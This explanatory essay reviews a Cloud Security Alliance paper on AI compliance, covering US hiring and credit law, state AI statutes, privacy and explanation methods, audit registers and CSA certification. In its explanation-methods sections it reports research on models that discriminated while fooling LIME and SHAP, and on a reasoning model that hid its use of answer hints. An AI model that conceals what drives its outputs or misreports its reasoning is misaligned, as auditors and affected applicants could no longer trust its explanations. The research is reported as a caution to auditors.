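If a hospital gives patient records to a vendor to train a product for other customers, the exception for treatment is unlikely to apply, and the vendor will usually need patients' authorization or de-identified data.

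### Hiring, housing and credit

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Schwenger and Pinault rightly apply it to software used in hiring and promotion, but they do not explain that an employer can violate the law without intending to discriminate. If a test screens out one group disproportionately, the employer must show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. This rule, known as disparate impact, is the most likely to apply to a model that has learned a bias from old hiring data.

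In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. He could not change the statute, so applicants can still sue. An employer that stopped testing its tools because federal enforcement had weakened would be taking a considerable risk.

The paper's main example is a case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against the tutoring company iTutorGroup under a separate law on age discrimination. It does not involve Title VII or disparate impact. The commission alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant was rejected at once, then applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court ruled on the claim. The case shows that using software is no defense, but a fixed age limit is much easier to prove than a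 bias hidden in a model.

Landlords and lenders have similar duties. The Fair Housing Act covers tenant screening and mortgages, and it protects all the groups in Title VII, plus disabled people and families with children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit scoring. Schwenger and Pinault wrongly include disability in that Act's list of protected characteristics and leave out income from public assistance, which is on the list.

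"Principles to Practice" also omits the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's most useful rule for AI. A lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons, at least on request, and a low score from a model does not count as a specific reason. US law therefore gives loan applicants, though not patients, something like a right to an explanation.

"Principles to Practice" lists New York City's law on automated hiring tools twice, under different names. In one entry, Schwenger and Pinault describe a "Bias in Algorithms Act" that requires audits of algorithms used by city agencies, and in the other, a law that gives consumers notice and an explanation. Both entries link to material on Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. These employers and agencies must have an independent bias audit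 from within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not require them to explain individual decisions. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, so a New York employer that relied on the first entry would have missed a law already in force.

Schwenger and Pinault describe the 2021–2022 version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act as bills proposed in several states, but the link they give is to a bill in the US Congress. Congress did not pass that version, the one before it or the 2023 version, so none of them created any duties.

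### New state laws and the attempt to override them

"Principles to Practice" briefly covers the other states, warning of a patchwork of laws and linking to a law firm's overview. Twelve days after the paper came out, Colorado's governor signed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Under the 2024 text, deployers must also assess their systems' effects, tell people about the systems, and offer an explanation and an appeal when a decision goes against someone.

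Colorado's legislature set its AI law to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 it postponed that date to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so companies should work from the current statute rather than summaries of the 2024 version.

Other states have chosen narrower laws. Three took effect on 1 January 2026:

- Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use it in employment decisions.
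- Texas bans AI developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate effect is not enough to prove intent.
- California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, much as the AI Act does for general-purpose models.

A separate California law, also in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's revoked order.

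A 2025 budget bill in Congress would have imposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies have to keep complying unless Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it.

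### Copyright and patents

Schwenger and Pinault write that a work made entirely by AI gets no US copyright, that a work made with AI can get it if a person contributed enough, and that a patent needs a human inventor. All of this still holds. In January 2025 the Copyright Office added that prompts alone do not normally give a user enough control to count as the author, and two months later a federal appeals court confirmed that an author must be human. The Patent and Trademark Office replaced the February 2024 guidance that the paper cites in November 2025, but it still treats AI as a tool, not an inventor. On training, Schwenger and Pinault suggest that fair use, which allows some copying without permission, might cover material scraped from the web, as it covered Google's book scanning. The first rulings support them only in part. In June 2025 one federal judge held that Anthropic could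 train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and another ruled for Meta largely because the authors suing it had shown too little evidence of market harm. Earlier that year, a third judge had rejected fair use for a company that trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Because the Anthropic ruling depended partly on how the company got its books, a company that trains its own model should keep proof of how it obtained each work.

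## Turning legal duties into company practice

Most of the practical measures that Schwenger and Pinault recommend are sensible, but the paper groups them by theme, such as fairness or security, and does not tie them to the laws it describes. A company that wants to use the advice has to put the measures in order, decide who does what, and work out which measure fulfills which legal duty. CSA has since done part of that work in a control framework and a certification program.

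### The advice in working order

Put in the order in which a company would need it, the advice of Schwenger and Pinault comes to this:

1. Write an internal policy, name the people responsible for developing, deploying and monitoring each system, and set up an ethics board to review proposed uses.
2. Select only training data that fit the purpose, check them for missing or rare groups, and remove or replace details that identify people.
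3. Publish a model card and use explanation methods to find out what drives the outputs.
4. Encrypt sensitive data, require multi-factor login, and simulate attacks on the model.
5. Set criteria for flagging outputs, and let people override what they find.
6. Audit the data, the model and its outputs for bias at regular intervals.
7. Keep logs of development, training and use, open a channel for complaints, and prepare an incident plan.
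8. Monitor the system continuously, and maintain a compliance plan.

The second step is less effective than it appears for a tool that learns from past hiring decisions. Schwenger and Pinault suggest adding synthetic examples when the data includes few people from a group. But if managers rejected good female applicants for ten years, synthetic examples that repeat this pattern will teach the model the same bias.

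The compliance plan in the last step is thin. It gives one sentence each to data security, bias and transparency, and includes no deadlines, job titles or named laws. Schwenger and Pinault are more careful about security. They recommend training models on inputs designed to fool them, but warn that this takes a lot of computing power and may not stop types of attack left out of the training.

### Two privacy techniques

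Schwenger and Pinault describe differential privacy as adding random noise to the training data, which masks individual records but preserves the overall patterns. Developers of large models more often add the noise during training, after limiting how far any one record can change the model. Formally, if two datasets differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given outcome may differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, usually with a tiny extra allowance. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and someone who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether a particular applicant was in the data. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148 and the guarantee is weak. Customers therefore can't judge how strong a vendor's differential privacy is unless the vendor states ε.

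The noise also reduces accuracy. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that the loss was greatest for groups with few training examples. A privacy measure can therefore worsen the bias that another measure is supposed to remove. Schwenger and Pinault do not mention this conflict.

In federated learning, each device or server trains the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. This suits a group of hospitals that cannot pool their patient records, but an employer that already keeps all its job applications in one database gains little from it. The changes can reveal training data, so developers often add encryption or differential privacy.

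### Explanation methods

LIME and SHAP estimate which inputs drove an output. Schwenger and Pinault recommend both without explaining how they work.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a job application, and records how the model's score changes. It then fits a simple formula to those results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula describes how the model behaves on applications very similar to that one and may be wrong for others.

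SHAP splits the difference between an applicant's score and the average score into a share for each input. If the average is 50 and the applicant scores 62, SHAP might add nine points for experience and five for a certificate, and subtract two for a gap in employment. Each input's share is the average change in the score when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. With many inputs, calculating this exactly takes too long, so the software approximates it.

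LIME and SHAP can both mislead. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built classifiers that discriminated by race while the explanations pointed to harmless inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), proved that for moderately complex models, SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. An explanation can help an investigator decide what to examine, but it is poor evidence that a tool is fair.

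### The image-generation case study

In Schwenger and Pinault's case study, the company trains its image generator on customer data, public data and synthetic data. It documents where the data came from and that people consented to this use. The model card covers the data's sources, composition and preprocessing. Users get each image with an explanation of the main factors behind it.

Every testing cycle includes a bias check and, for sensitive uses, a human review. Reviewers look at an output if it is unexpected or potentially harmful, if the model's behavior changes, or if its confidence falls below a threshold. The team consists of business staff, technical owners and data scientists; the paper does not mention a lawyer. If an audit finds that the model favors some groups or repeats stereotypes, the company retrains or adjusts it.

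Schwenger and Pinault present the unnamed company's approach as successful but do not report how many images the reviewers flagged, what the audits found, or whether retraining helped. Their account of consent is also hard to believe for the public data, unless the company asked everyone whose work or likeness it used.

"Principles to Practice" does not name the fairness metric either. When users ask for pictures of nurses, the target could be that half are men or that the share of men matches the real workforce, and a model that met one target would fail the other. A target can also go wrong, as it did with Google's Gemini, which the paper cites elsewhere as an example of biased images. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and it did so even in historical scenes where that made no sense.

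The explanations are the least convincing part. LIME and SHAP explain a single number, such as a score, but an image has perhaps a million pixels, so somebody must first decide which property of the image to explain. *What the DAAM* (Tang and colleagues, 2022) offered a partial solution for the image generator Stable Diffusion. It used the model's internal attention values to draw a heat map for each word of the prompt, showing which parts of the image the word influenced. Such a map can show that the word "doctor" shaped the figure in the middle, but not why the figure is a man.

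Text generators have a similar problem. Asking a model for its reasons is unreliable, as Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that year, used a hint, it acknowledged this in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

### From duty to control: an example

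"Principles to Practice" does not include a table that links each legal duty to a control, an owner and evidence. The register below is an illustration and does not come from CSA or any regulator. It covers a hypothetical employer that buys a tool to score job applicants in the EU, California and New York City. The score counts for more than any other single factor, but a recruiter reads each application and makes the decision.

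| Duty | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: lawful basis for using applicants' data (GDPR, Article 6) | Balancing test before launch, repeated for any new use | Privacy counsel | Signed and dated test |
| EU: no decision by software alone, unless an exception applies (GDPR, Article 22) | Recruiter reads the file and records a reason before rejecting anyone | Head of recruitment | Recorded reasons; share of scores overruled |
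| EU: deployer duties from December 2027 (AI Act, Article 26) | Trained overseers; logs kept for at least six months; notice to workers and applicants | HR systems manager | Training records; log settings; copies of notices |
| California: ADMT rules from January 2027, if the software replaces human judgment | Reviewers who understand the score, see other information and can overrule it; notice and appeal process ready in case they fall short | Head of recruitment | Monthly sample of reviewed files; draft notice |
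| California: four years' retention of automated hiring data under state civil rights rules | Separate retention setting for California applicants | HR systems manager | Retention schedule; deletion log |
| New York City: independent bias audit within the past year, with a published summary | Annual audit; tool switches off when the audit expires | Compliance manager | Audit report; dated copy of the web page |
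| New York City: notice ten business days before use | No scoring until the notice period ends | Recruitment operations manager | Time stamps of notice and first score |
| US: no unjustified disparate impact (Title VII) | Quarterly comparison of selection rates; investigation of large gaps | Employment counsel | Calculations; record of action taken |

Two rows of the register cover human review, and in both the employer's legal position depends on whether the review is real. If recruiters overrule none of 2,000 scores, a regulator will have good reason to doubt that they are making the decisions. The rules on keeping records also conflict. California requires four years and the AI Act at least six months, while the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so a single worldwide retention period would be a mistake.

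The vendor will hold much of the evidence. The employer should use the contract to secure access to logs and test results, because it will have little leverage after paying.

### Calculating the impact ratio

Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply, and the tool selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, or 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

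Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb does not settle whether the employer broke the law, whichever side of 0.8 the ratio falls on. Eight more women would have brought the ratio in the example to exactly 0.8, with little change in how the tool treats women.

Sample size matters too. If the tool treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand times with 900 applicants, but about one time in three with 90 applicants and the same rates. An employer should therefore report the counts behind a ratio and be cautious about drawing conclusions from a small round of hiring.

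New York City requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 for women and keep using the tool without breaking the city's law, but rejected women could use that figure in a Title VII lawsuit. The city's audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not age or disability, so it isn't designed to catch age limits like those in iTutorGroup's software.

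### Insurance against false outputs

Schwenger and Pinault suggest that companies could insure themselves against a model's errors. They call this "hallucination insurance", after the common term for a model's false statements. It would cover the cost of correcting errors, legal fees, lost business, data breaches and possibly fines. Citing unnamed experts, they expect such policies to become common, and they rightly add that insurance does not replace human oversight.

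Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for AI errors, including hallucinations, through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's cover pays only if a model performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, so a chatbot that was wrong one time in ten at assessment would not trigger a payment if its error rate stayed the same.

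Other insurers are removing AI cover from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US market, issued optional clauses that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in policies that protect directors and professionals. A company should read its existing policies at renewal before it looks for a new one.

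Two of the promised benefits need qualifying. Many jurisdictions do not allow insurers to pay regulatory fines. Some losses are also too small to insure. In the Air Canada case that Schwenger and Pinault cite, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds.

Insurance and certification have started to merge. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance linked to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its public registry.

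### CSA's papers of late 2024

CSA began to fill the gap between duty and practice within six months. In October 2024 it published a second paper on organizational responsibilities, covering governance, risk and compliance. For each responsibility, CSA discusses measurable criteria, roles, implementation, monitoring, access control and applicable rules. It defines roles with the RACI model, which distinguishes between those who do a task, those who answer for it, those who are consulted and those who are informed.

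This is close to the owner and evidence columns in the register, but it leaves the reader to work out much of the detail. The Cloud Security Alliance describes 39 roles, but for threat modeling (the search for ways to attack a system) it says only that the company must designate the key people. One suggested metric is the number of threats found, which can rise because a system is unsafe or because the team looked harder.

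A month later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2024) released a paper on auditing AI, *AI Risk Management: Thinking Beyond Regulatory Boundaries*, from the same working group as "Principles to Practice". It covers AI systems from development to decommissioning and includes sample questions for auditors, who should look for unintended behavior as well as compliance. The paper helps auditors gather evidence, but they also need an agreed list of controls to test.

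### The AI Controls Matrix

CSA published that list in July 2025 as the *AI Controls Matrix* (AICM), a free spreadsheet. It divides responsibility among five roles: model providers, platforms that connect models to business systems, application providers, AI customers and cloud providers. In the hiring example, the employer is an AI customer and the vendor is an application provider. The AI Act uses different roles, so a company has to classify itself separately under each.

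*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the current version of the matrix, which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains. One domain has 13 controls for model security, which cover threats including theft of model weights and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. A company can assess itself or a supplier with the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire of 320 questions. Users of the matrix identify their AI systems, select the controls for their role, implement them and check the result with the questionnaire.

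Bregkou also compares the 247 controls with five outside frameworks:

| Framework | Full match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's cybersecurity agency | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| Two voluntary AI risk frameworks from the US standards agency NIST | 18 | 119 | 110 |

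The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to EU AI Act Mapping* (2025) compares each CSA control with the AI Act to find a counterpart. Bregkou attributes the 85 controls without a match to matters such as data centers and encryption, which the Act does not regulate in detail. These gaps do not indicate 85 missing legal duties. The 50 full matches also do not show what share of the Act a company has covered. To find out, a compliance manager would have to start from the articles that bind the company and look for a control for each.

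The AI Act is also the only law among the five compared. For the hiring tool, the comparison helps only with the AI Act row of the register. The employer has to work out its duties under the GDPR, California and New York City law, and Title VII itself.

### STAR for AI, and what certification shows

STAR for AI is CSA's assurance program based on the matrix. According to CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, a company at Level 1 assesses itself with the questionnaire and publishes the result in CSA's registry. It can add a badge by passing Valid-AI-ted, an automated check of its answers. Neither step involves an outside auditor.

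The first version of Level 2, from November 2025, required certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and a questionnaire that passed an automated check. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allowed companies to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set a date for fixing them. A "yes" on a listing from that period may therefore refer to a control that still had minor gaps.

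CSA widened Level 2 in November 2026 (Catugal, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level*). A company can now combine the matrix with ISO/IEC 27001 (the general standard for information security), ISO/IEC 42001, or both. A fourth route builds on SOC 2, a type of auditor's report common among US cloud firms. All four routes still require the automated check. For the three ISO routes, CSA's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) sets rules for assessing the matrix as part of the audit and requires the auditor to submit the result.

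A Level 2 listing is thus reasonable evidence that an outsider has examined a company's controls, but none of the laws in the register treats it as proof of compliance. Under the AI Act, a provider gets a presumption of conformity only from standards that the EU has formally recognized. The first is EN 18286, which supports compliance with Article 17, the provider's duty to run a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July, and it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ISO/IEC 42001 carries no such presumption. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the EU's AI Office had found it not fully aligned with the Act as early as May 2024, the same month Schwenger and Pinault recommended the standard.

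The questionnaire may be the most useful part of a vendor's listing for the employer in the example, because it shows where the vendor thinks its responsibility ends. The employer still has to notify applicants, review their files and calculate its own selection rates.
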